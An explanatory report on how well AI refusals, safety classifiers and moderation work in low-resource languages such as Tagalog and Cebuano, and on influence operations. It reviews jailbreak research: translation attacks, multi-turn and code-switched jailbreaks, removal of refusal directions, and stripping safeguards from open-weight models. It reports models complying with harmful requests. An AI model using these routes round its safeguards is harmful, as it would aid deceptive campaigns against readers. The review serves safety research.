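# AI Safeguards and Influence Operations in Low-Resource Languages

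## What are low-resource languages, and what protects readers and users in them?

AI safeguards are the training, software and rules that companies use to keep AI models from producing harmful content and to keep such content from spreading. Developers do most of their safety training in English, as Marx and Dunaiski note in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (2026). If the safeguards work less well in other languages, speakers of those languages may see more harmful content, and people running hidden political campaigns may find it easier to produce. The Philippines is a good place to look for such a gap because tens of millions of people there speak Tagalog or Cebuano, and AI developers have little text in either language.

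A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training AI systems, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples that a person has marked with the right answer, such as posts sorted into hateful and harmless. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a survey and interview study of four such languages, counts Tamil as low-resource although more than 80 million people speak it.

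### Measuring how much data a language has

Safety researchers usually estimate a language's resources from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use as training text. It publishes the percentage of its pages in each language. By the usual convention, a language with more than 1 per cent of pages is high-resource, one with 0.1 to 1 per cent is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1 per cent is low-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses all three bands. Marx and Dunaiski use the 0.1 per cent line to class Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu as low-resource.

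The bands are a convenience, and studies can place the same language in different ones. Bengali is medium-resource in the 2026 paper's list but low-resource in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test requests in English and nine other languages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that there is no universal cutoff and also tries a different measure, a language's share of online content divided by its share of the world's native speakers. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), the source of a much-quoted 79 per cent success rate against that model, uses a scheme based on labelled and unlabelled data, considered separately. Under that scheme, about 94 per cent of the world's languages are low-resource, with some 1.2 billion speakers between them.

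Tagalog is clearly a low-resource language by its share of web text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well AI models command 30 languages, reports that Tagalog made up 0.010 per cent of pages in a 2026 web crawl and English 41.06 per cent, or roughly one Tagalog page for every 4,100 English ones. Indonesian, a related language, made up 1.10 per cent. Icelandic, with about 370,000 speakers, had nearly four times as many pages as Tagalog, which has 80 million speakers by the paper's count. The paper attributes Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being largely in English. W3Techs' survey of websites, *Usage of Tagalog as content language broken down by web servers* (2026), also finds Tagalog on less than 0.1 per cent of sites. M-GATE does not cover Cebuano, and a comparable figure for that language is hard to find.

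These percentages are rough. Common Crawl relies on software that guesses the main language of each page, so a page that mixes Tagalog and English counts under only one of them. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), automatic tools also give the wrong label around 95 per cent of the time for many low-resource languages, and the clean text that remains often comes from a few places, such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. To help measure the problem, Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tests language-detection software on web text in 109 languages.

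Even so, across the M-GATE languages, translation quality rises with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share (a correlation of 0.86). The penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with successive models, so older results may overstate it.

### Tagalog, Filipino, Taglish and Cebuano

Tagalog is the language of Manila and much of southern Luzon. About 33 million people speak it natively and another 54 million as a second language. Filipino, which shares official status with English, is a standardised form of Tagalog. People disagree about whether the two are separate languages. *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco et al., 2025), a test of AI models on Philippine languages, follows the government's language commission in separating them, while *Batayan* (2025), another such test, uses the names interchangeably. The distinction probably makes little difference for judging AI safeguards, since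 the written forms are so close.

Taglish, the everyday mix of Tagalog and English, matters more. *Batayan* cites an argument that Filipinos use Taglish, not Filipino, as their common language, and notes that text from social media and recorded interviews contains some of this mixing, which linguists call code-switching. A safeguard that does well on textbook Tagalog could therefore fail on posts that mix in English.

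Cebuano is a related but distinct language of the central Visayas and most of Mindanao. It shares some vocabulary and word-building rules with Tagalog. One recent estimate is 20 million native speakers. Miranda and colleagues give over 28 million speakers, but they give the same number for Filipino in the Philippines, so it may be unreliable. The 2020 census does not settle the matter, because many Cebuano speakers call their language Bisaya, a word that can also cover other Visayan languages. In the Philippine Statistics Authority's release on the census, *Tagalog is the language generally spoken in 10.52 million households*, 39.9 per cent of households report speaking mainly Tagalog at home, 16.0 per cent "Bisaya/Binisaya" and 6.5 per cent Cebuano. The last two add up to 22.5 per cent, which is probably closer to the real figure for Cebuano than 6.5.

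Tagalog is better resourced than Cebuano by some measures but not others. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) lists 107 million sentences of Tagalog-only text, about 26 times the 4.11 million for Cebuano. But it lists more pairs of text and English translation for Cebuano (484,000) than for Tagalog (70,600). *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project at Meta, classed Tagalog as high-resource because it found at least a million public samples pairing Tagalog with some other language. Zulu and Xhosa also met that threshold, though both are low-resource by the Common Crawl measure.

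Tagalog also has more labelled data than Cebuano. Among the datasets that FilBench brings together, the largest in Filipino has 90,000 items and the largest Cebuano-only dataset has 1,310. *Building the Language Resource for a Cebuano-Filipino Neural Machine Translation System* (2021) describes earlier Philippine work as concentrated on Filipino, and the project had to use Bible translations and Wikipedia to get Cebuano text. But Tagalog is well supplied only by comparison with Cebuano. Before the project behind *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), the existing Tagalog collections with hand-marked grammar held 149 sentences in total, while Indonesian had about 7,600.

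### Four protections

Four kinds of protection stand between a harmful text and its reader, and each could be weaker in a language like these.

The earliest protection is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, which its developer teaches it through refusal training. Refusals can stop someone who openly asks a commercial chatbot for false criminal accusations against a candidate, but they do much less against requests that look ordinary. A request for fifty short comments praising a mayor's new road may look the same whether the comments are for an advertising agency or a network of fake accounts. Users can get round refusals with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its training should prevent. They can also remove refusals by retraining an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

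Developers, and companies that build products on their models, often add a safety classifier. This is a separate model, also called a guard model, that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful so that the system can block the harmful ones. It can catch what the chatbot fails to refuse, but it has to work in the language being used, and labelled examples of harmful Cebuano for training it are scarce. A classifier that checks one text at a time also cannot detect that 300 accounts are about to post it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

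Content moderation applies once a text is online, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It consists of the rules, software and people that a platform uses to remove, limit or label posts. The platform company sets the rules and often hires contractors to supply the reviewers. Elswah and colleagues name Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix as the main contractors for the languages they studied, none of which is Philippine. Unlike an AI developer, the platform company can see when many accounts share a device or post in a coordinated way, so it can remove a whole network at once. However, it can act only on its own platform and mostly cannot see encrypted private messages. It often acts after many people have seen a post, and reviewers or filters that misread the language will also remove harmless posts.

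Local journalists and fact-checkers, such as those at Rappler and Vera Files in the Philippines, check political claims. They cannot delete anything, and a correction usually comes later than the rumour and reaches fewer people. But reporters can find out who paid for a campaign, which no filter can do from the text alone. Search engines and chatbots also draw on their articles. Without such articles, a language can have data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable text in that language that a few sources can dominate search results and chatbot answers. This protection depends more on reporters and their salaries than on training data, so a better AI model would not replace it.

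A chatbot's refusals and the classifiers around it matter only if someone uses that chatbot, so they don't affect a campaign that pays people to write its posts. A finding that chatbots refuse less often in Tagalog is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how much propaganda Tagalog speakers see.

### People who misuse models and people they target

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Open campaigning does not count, even if it is misleading, and neither does a false rumour that people pass on because they believe it. An operation can use true statements, for example by having a hundred fake accounts repeat them.

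A language gap affects the people running an operation differently from the people they target. Weaker refusals in Cebuano help operators only if refusals in English would have stopped the work. Operators can often write requests in English and ask for Cebuano output, or translate the result afterwards. The gap may also hurt them, because a model that knows little Cebuano is likely to write it badly, and native speakers may notice.

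People targeted by an influence operation have fewer ways around weak language support than the operator does. A reader of Cebuano posts depends on whatever moderation and reporting exist in Cebuano. If that reader asks a chatbot about a candidate, the answer may rest on a handful of pages, even when nobody has attempted a jailbreak. A filter that misjudges the language can also remove speakers' harmless posts. Studies of refusals mostly measure what an operator can get a model to produce, so other kinds of evidence are needed to show what happens to readers.

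### How researchers score safeguards

Researchers usually measure refusals by the harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with harmful content. If a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 50 such requests, the rate is 10 per cent, but the other 45 answers may not be refusals. Marx and Dunaiski sorted replies by hand into safe, harmful, and unrelated or invalid, and the last group includes gibberish. A model that barely understands Zulu can therefore have a low harmful response rate without refusing any requests.

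Classifiers need more than one number, because they can fail in two directions. Suppose a classifier reads 100 posts, 10 of them truly harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless posts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, here 6 of 10, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 6 of 15, or 40 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Accuracy would be misleading because this classifier gets 87 of the 100 posts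 right, while one that never flagged anything would get 90.

Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, screens 1,000 posts of which only 10 are harmful, it will flag about 6 harmful posts and 99 harmless ones, and its precision will fall to about 6 per cent. Test sets often contain a much larger share of harmful items than a real feed does, so precision can be far higher in a test than in actual use.

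Most classifiers give each post a score, and somebody has to choose how high a score counts as harmful. With a lower threshold, the classifier in the table might catch 9 of the 10 harmful posts but also flag 36 harmless ones, for a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent. To summarise performance across all thresholds, researchers plot precision against recall at each one and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier that ranks every harmful post above every harmless one scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the share of harmful posts in the test set, here 0.10. An AUPRC of 0.5 would be well above chance on these 100 posts but no better than chance on a set where half the posts are harmful. Scores for two languages are therefore comparable only if their test sets have a similar share of harmful posts.

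## Do chatbots refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages?

In 2023, chatbots refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, in some cases by a wide margin. More recent models usually refuse a harmful request made in a single message, whether it is in English or Zulu, though a small gap probably remains. When someone spreads the request over a longer conversation, the same models often give harmful answers in every language, including English. The main studies all leave out Tagalog and Cebuano, so conclusions about Philippine languages must rest on evidence from other languages.

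### Two studies from 2023

The figure of 79 per cent against GPT-4 comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, and put them into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and labelled each one as harmful, refused or unclear. An answer counted as harmful if it engaged with the request. The unclear group holds nonsense and answers that neither helped nor refused. The results, as percentages of the 520 requests, were:

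| Language | Resource group | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | Medium | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Hindi | High | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
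| Arabic | High | 3.7 | 93.9 | 2.5 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Italian | High | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | (baseline) | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The 79 per cent figure, which no single language reached, is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It therefore describes an attacker who tries all four and keeps whatever works. An attacker who sent each request in only one of them would have succeeded about 35 per cent of the time on average. Trying all four languages in the other groups worked for 22 per cent of requests in medium-resource languages and 11 per cent in high-resource languages. The 79 per cent is far higher than either, and these are fairer comparisons than the 1 per cent for English, which comes from one attempt per request.

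Yong and colleagues also tested an English jailbreak text that was then circulating online. It succeeded 56 per cent of the time, slightly more often than translating requests into Zulu, and the answers were more detailed. An operator who could write English therefore had little to gain from switching to Zulu, even in 2023.

The other early study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is the source of the MultiJail test set. It covered two scenarios. In the "unintentional" scenario, a person asks a harmful question in their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, the person adds an English jailbreak text to the question. Native speakers translated 315 English questions into nine languages, and the researchers put them to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also graded the answers, after machine translation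 into English. In a smaller pilot, its grades had agreed well with those of human raters.

The harmful response rates for seven of the ten languages, in per cent, show how different the two scenarios are:

| Language | ChatGPT, question alone | GPT-4, question alone | ChatGPT, with jailbreak text | GPT-4, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 44.4 |
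| Vietnamese | 7.9 | 4.8 | 81.3 | 34.3 |
| Thai | 18.1 | 5.1 | 81.9 | 46.7 |
| Bengali | 28.3 | 12.7 | 83.2 | 38.4 |
| Kiswahili | 7.9 | 6.4 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| Javanese | 8.6 | 11.4 | 71.4 | 52.4 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the chatbots gave harmful answers about three times as often in the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese) as in the high-resource ones. The average rates were 14.9 against 4.3 per cent for ChatGPT, and 10.2 against 3.6 per cent for GPT-4. Bengali accounts for most of the difference for ChatGPT. Its rate in Kiswahili was the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and its rate in Thai was higher than in either Kiswahili or Javanese. The amount of web text in a language was therefore only a rough guide to how reliably ChatGPT refused harmful requests in it.

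Adding the jailbreak text raised the rates everywhere and mostly removed the pattern. English remained somewhat safer than the average of the other nine languages (28 against 41 per cent for GPT-4), but for ChatGPT the low-resource languages did no worse than the high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak text affected the model so strongly that the language of the question hardly mattered.

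The scenario without the jailbreak text better represents ordinary users, who aren't trying to trick the chatbot. In that scenario, ChatGPT in 2023 gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the dangerous questions asked in Bengali, but to almost none of the same questions in English.

### The 2026 retest

In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski, computer scientists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested whether these attacks still worked. They tried the attacks in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini.

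The single requests were machine-translated MultiJail questions with no jailbreak text. Most of them failed to produce harmful answers. DeepSeek was the only model with a harmful answer rate above 10 per cent in any language, at 17.4 per cent in Zulu and 13.0 per cent in Kiswahili. The difference in harmful answers between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

This is weaker evidence of equal protection than it sounds, because the researchers kept only the translations that scored well above average on three quality measures, which left 47 questions. DeepSeek's 17.4 per cent in Zulu is about eight answers. All seven models also had their lowest harmful response rate in English, which would be surprising if language made no difference. There is probably a small gap that 47 questions were too few to measure.

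The multi-turn test started from an existing collection of 537 English conversations in which human testers had got a model to produce harmful content over several messages. After the same quality filter, 55 conversations remained. The researchers first sent machine translations of the original messages, in order, to all seven models. Then native speakers held their own conversations with three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok), correcting the translations and adapting to the replies. The mean harmful response rates, in per cent, were:

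| Language | Fixed messages, seven models | Native speakers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| Average given in the paper | 59.8 | 75.8 |

The chatbots gave harmful responses in English at least as often as in the African languages. With the fixed messages, the harmful response rate in English ranged from 52.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The rates ranged from 60.0 to 78.2 per cent in Afrikaans and from 41.8 to 70.9 per cent in Kiswahili. Xhosa and Zulu had lower rates, but also more unrelated and garbled answers.

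These rates are high partly because the researchers chose only conversations that had already worked against a model, so the rates do not measure how often an average attempt would succeed. Those conversations had worked in English, which probably makes English look worse relative to the other languages. With 55 conversations, each model's rate in each language has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates in English and Afrikaans is four conversations.

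The rise from 59.8 to 75.8 per cent needs even more caution, because the two averages cover different models. The higher one excludes Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model. The averages also seem to be weighted differently. The 59.8 is the simple mean of the five language rates, but the simple mean of the native speakers' rates is 72.1, so the 75.8 probably gives more weight to languages with more conversations. The figures in the paper's conclusion are slightly different, at 59.5 and 77.1 per cent.

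The success rate rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and by 12 or 13 points in Xhosa and Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski take the rise as evidence that poor translation had been holding the attacks back, and it surely played some part in Xhosa and Zulu. But a simpler explanation for much of the rise is that people, unlike the fixed messages, could react to what the model said. Success rates also varied by speaker, from 29 to 79 per cent among the three Zulu speakers, and only one person tested Kiswahili.

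### Have refusals of single requests improved since 2023?

Marx and Dunaiski argue that safeguards have improved, comparing their low single-turn rates of harmful responses with a rate of 83.49 per cent for Kiswahili in the 2023 study. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* shows in its detailed results that this figure is for ChatGPT in the intentional scenario, where jailbreak text was added to the questions. Marx and Dunaiski's retest used translated questions alone, and the comparable 2023 figure is 7.94 per cent, or 25 harmful answers out of 315.

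In the retest, DeepSeek's Kiswahili rate was 13.0 per cent and the other six models' rates were 10 per cent or lower. Compared like for like, the Kiswahili results show no clear decline.

The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of Zulu requests in 2023. In the retest, no model exceeded 17.4 per cent, and GPT-4o, the model most closely related to GPT-4 among the seven tested, stayed at or below 10 per cent. The two studies used different requests, and the retest's filter kept only the best translations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but test design alone probably doesn't explain so large a fall.

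### Why nonsense does not count as safety

A low rate of harmful responses can make a language look better protected than it is when many of the other responses are nonsense, as GPT-4's results in Hmong show. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 29 per cent of requests in Hmong and 53 per cent in Zulu, but it refused fewer than 5 per cent of the Hmong requests, compared with 17 per cent of the Zulu ones. Two-thirds of the Hmong responses were unclear, in many cases because GPT-4 identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Among the clear responses, 86 per cent were harmful in Hmong and 76 per cent in Zulu.

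GPT-4's poor command of Hmong kept its rate of harmful responses in Hmong down. Developers are steadily removing this protection because they want their models to speak more languages. If a model's Hmong improves faster than its refusals, its harmful response rate in Hmong will rise. Nonsensical answers also don't help users in trouble, such as someone who asks about self-harm and needs to be directed to help.

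Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, is a similar case. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* reports a harmful response rate of 1.3 per cent in Bengali and 0.6 per cent in English. These rates don't show that the model is almost equally safe in both languages, because 41 per cent of its Bengali answers were invalid, compared with none of its English ones.

The same problem affects the retest's finding that language made no significant difference to single requests. For that calculation, Marx and Dunaiski grouped unrelated answers with harmless ones. When they separated harmful, harmless and unrelated answers, language made a significant difference (p < 0.001), mainly because the models produced more irrelevant or garbled text in some languages. Counting all nonsense as a safeguard failure would overstate the danger, so results are clearest when the harmful,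 refused and nonsensical shares are reported separately, as in the 2023 studies.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government offices and AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in a joint exercise that ran until about February 2025. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which belong to which model.

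The exercise covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full test set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, some of them harmless. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. A safe but irrelevant answer counted as unacceptable, so the share of unacceptable answers is not the harmful response rate. Annotators could also label an answer "not applicable" if it fitted neither category.

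On average, 85.1 per cent of answers from one model and 73.7 per cent from the other were acceptable. Every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, and French was about one point away. On privacy, the safest language scored higher than English, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The gap between English and other languages was clearest for jailbreaking. For at least one model, only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. Japan's team found that 63.7 per cent of jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English. In the Korean tests, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. Japanese is a high-resource language by the Common Crawl measure, so a lack of web text cannot fully explain the gap.

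Kenya's team found that where the English answer was a clear refusal, the Kiswahili answer sometimes gave part of the harmful information before refusing. Some replies were in English or a mixture of the two languages, and others repeated the prompt or answered a different question. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so it is risky to generalize about how safe chatbots are in a language.

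The exercise also raises doubts about automatic grading. An AI model graded all the answers first, and human reviewers then disagreed with its labels in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15.0 per cent of Telugu cases. The model's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. MultiJail also used an AI grader, so it may have missed some answers like these.

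Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Their main results come from one test run per language, most languages had few annotators, and many prompts were translations that did not suit the local culture. In a later joint exercise on AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), participants used two AI graders and had annotators record more about the quality of each answer.

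The choice of languages depended partly on which ones the institutes' staff could read, and the Philippines was not among the listed participants. But taking part does not give a country much say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures.

A separate exercise in Singapore in 2025 covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and focused on cultural bias. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), testers found more ways past the safeguards in the regional languages than in English. This result adds only a little to the evidence on refusals, because giving a stereotyped answer is a different kind of failure from helping with a crime.

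### South Asian languages

The most alarming results by far come from *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, with about 45,000 prompts. In free-form conversation, the "jailbreak success rate" was close to 100 per cent for every model.

That number is very weak evidence about harm. Nearly all of the prompts behind it wrap a harmless task, based on a Wikipedia passage, in wording that resembles an attack. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if the model did the task without refusing. A rate of 100 per cent therefore means the models did harmless work when the request looked suspicious, which many users would want.

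The benchmark also has some plainly harmful requests, which are more useful. In free-form conversation, the share that models failed to refuse ranged from 12 per cent (GPT-4o) to 21 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B). There were only five such requests per language, 60 in all, so these rates represent roughly 7 to 13 answers. The software counted any answer without a recognisable refusal as a failure to refuse, which could include nonsense. For eight of the 12 models, it found no listed unsafe terms in any of the answers.

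Another part of the benchmark required models to output a decision to comply, refuse or abstain in a fixed format. It used 150 harmful requests per language. For ten of the models, about 2 per cent or less of the answers contained unsafe terms. The exceptions were Qwen 1.5 7B, at 12 per cent, and Sarvam 1 Base, at 39 per cent. Sarvam's developer built it specifically for Indian languages, so proficiency in a language evidently does not make a model safe in it.

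*IndicJR* can show that some models fail in Hindi or Odia, but not that they fail more often in those languages than in English, because it has no English results for the same prompts.

### Reviews and system cards

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), however, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists. Much of its evidence on jailbreaks, including the two studies from 2023, comes from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weaker evidence about newer models. The review also cites *IndicJR* as showing that safety declines consistently as a language's resources decrease, but *IndicJR*'s results do not fit that description well. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri combined English attack wording with South Asian text, Urdu and Hindi had the highest jailbreak rates, even though Hindi has more web text than most of the other languages tested.

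The review is more persuasive on harms that translated English test sets miss. It describes a study in Hausa, a West African language, in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. People asking about such products are not attempting a jailbreak, and translated questions about bombs and hacking would not reveal the problem.

The review also cites a study of code-switching, in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67 per cent of the time and GPT-4's 40 per cent of the time. Those prompts were artificial mixtures of several languages, so the results may not carry over to Taglish.

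For newer models, the main public evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model answered single harmful requests harmlessly at a high rate and seldom refused harmless ones. In longer conversations it behaved much like its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it did better on a new multi-turn test about election integrity, which is closer to influence operations than most subjects in the multilingual studies.

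A model can have a low overall rate of harmful responses and still give them more often in some languages than in others. Suppose a tenth of the test requests were in low-resource languages, and the model gave harmful answers to 10 per cent of those and to none of the others. The overall harmful response rate would be 1 per cent. Detecting the gap requires a separate rate for each language.

### What this means for Tagalog and Cebuano

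Tagalog and Cebuano are not among the 12 translated languages in the 2023 GPT-4 study, and they are also missing from MultiJail and its 30-language pilot, the South African retest, *IndicJR* and the joint government exercise on refusals. SEA-SafeguardBench, a set of safety prompts for Southeast Asian languages, tests classifiers, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse harmful requests.

Javanese and Malay are the closest relatives of Tagalog in these studies. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 per cent of plain questions in Javanese, compared with 1 per cent in English, and another 13 per cent of its Javanese answers were invalid. In the joint exercise, the models sometimes confused Malay with similar languages, and some Malay answers opened with a warning but still included part of the harmful instructions. Similar failures in Tagalog would not be surprising.

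The amount of web text is little further help. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095 per cent of Common Crawl, according to Marx and Dunaiski, but when native speakers tested models in both languages, the harmful response rate was 89 per cent in Afrikaans and 63 per cent in Kiswahili. The models may have benefited from the much larger amount of text in Dutch, which is closely related to Afrikaans. Tagalog has almost the same share of Common Crawl but no such relative, although it has many English and Spanish loanwords.

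My cautious guess is that recent chatbots probably refuse most plain harmful requests in Tagalog, with somewhat more lapses than in English. Cebuano is harder to predict.

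## Why does refusal training carry over poorly between languages, and can it be repaired?

Refusal training carries over poorly when a model has learned enough of a language to answer a harmful request, but not enough to identify the request as one it should refuse. Further training can close much of the gap in small open-weight models, even in languages not included in that training. However, this training often makes the models worse at mathematics, and it makes some of them refuse more harmless questions.

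### How a model can answer a request it should refuse

A model learns languages during pretraining by predicting the next word in a huge amount of web text. Even if only one page in 10,000 is in Tagalog, that is still a lot of Tagalog. The model doesn't have to learn every fact again in each language, because it can connect Tagalog words with concepts it learned from English text. It may be able to explain in Tagalog how a vaccine works even if nearly everything it has read about vaccines was in English.

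Refusal training comes after pretraining and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse similar ones. If someone asks in Tagalog for a fake arrest warrant that names a candidate, the model may connect the request with English concepts well enough to write the warrant, but not closely enough to refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the ability to answer spreads to more languages than the tendency to refuse.

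The reason refusals lag behind is less clear. The training data may contain too few refusals in the language. Pretraining may also have included too little ordinary text in the language, in which case even good examples of refusals would have little effect. Or the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests may be too similar in that language. These explanations are compatible, since a shortage of pretraining text could make the representations too similar.

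### Too few refusals or too little text?

If a lack of refusal examples were the whole problem, translating the English ones should solve it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They machine-translated an English safety dataset so that every language had the same amount of data, then trained the model on all of it. The harmful rates, in per cent, were:

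| Training | Five high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Example answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. Before any safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because safety training improved safety more in the high-resource languages.

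Reinforcement learning did especially badly because it relied on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The reward model gave the higher score to the better of two answers 63 per cent of the time in high-resource languages but 49 per cent of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining. This is plausible, but their most direct test gives it only weak support. When they repeated the training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the rate of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in both language groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

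The study's results are also hard to interpret for two reasons. The translations into Kamba or Igbo were probably worse than those into French, so the low-resource languages had the same amount of data but of lower quality. And the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which made up about 72 per cent of the low-resource answers after training on examples.

A later experiment suggests that neither shortage is an absolute barrier. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the newer Llama 3.1 8B on 100 safety examples in each of seven languages. They then measured how often MultiJail attacks succeeded, counting any answer except a meaningful refusal as a success. Ordinary training on example answers cut the attack success rate in Chinese from 20.3 to 9.8 per cent, but the rate in Swahili rose slightly, from 37.8 to 39.4 per cent. This part of the experiment matches the Llama 2 results.

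However, a different training method cut the Swahili rate to 10.8 per cent using the same translated examples. The model must already have learned enough Swahili to refuse in it, and 100 examples were enough to get it to do so. For a language with much less text than Swahili, pretraining could still limit the model's ability to refuse.

### Do all languages share one refusal mechanism?

Each layer of a model represents a request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get what is called a refusal direction. Removing this direction while the model runs makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse.

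*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a refusal direction calculated from English requests affected refusals in all 14 languages tested. For example, Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with 57 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, a West African language. Deleting the English direction raised the rate to 87 per cent, and adding it lowered the rate to 28 per cent. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai also worked across languages.

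The models therefore seem to share one refusal mechanism across languages rather than have a separate one for each, and harmful requests in some languages probably fail to trigger it. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but lay closer together in other languages. The harmful requests that models failed to refuse tended to lie between the clusters.

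Their measure of separation does not predict refusals well, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two clusters were better separated in Yoruba (a score of 0.32) than in German (0.22), but the model complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. Poor separation may be part of the explanation, but something else must differ between the two languages.

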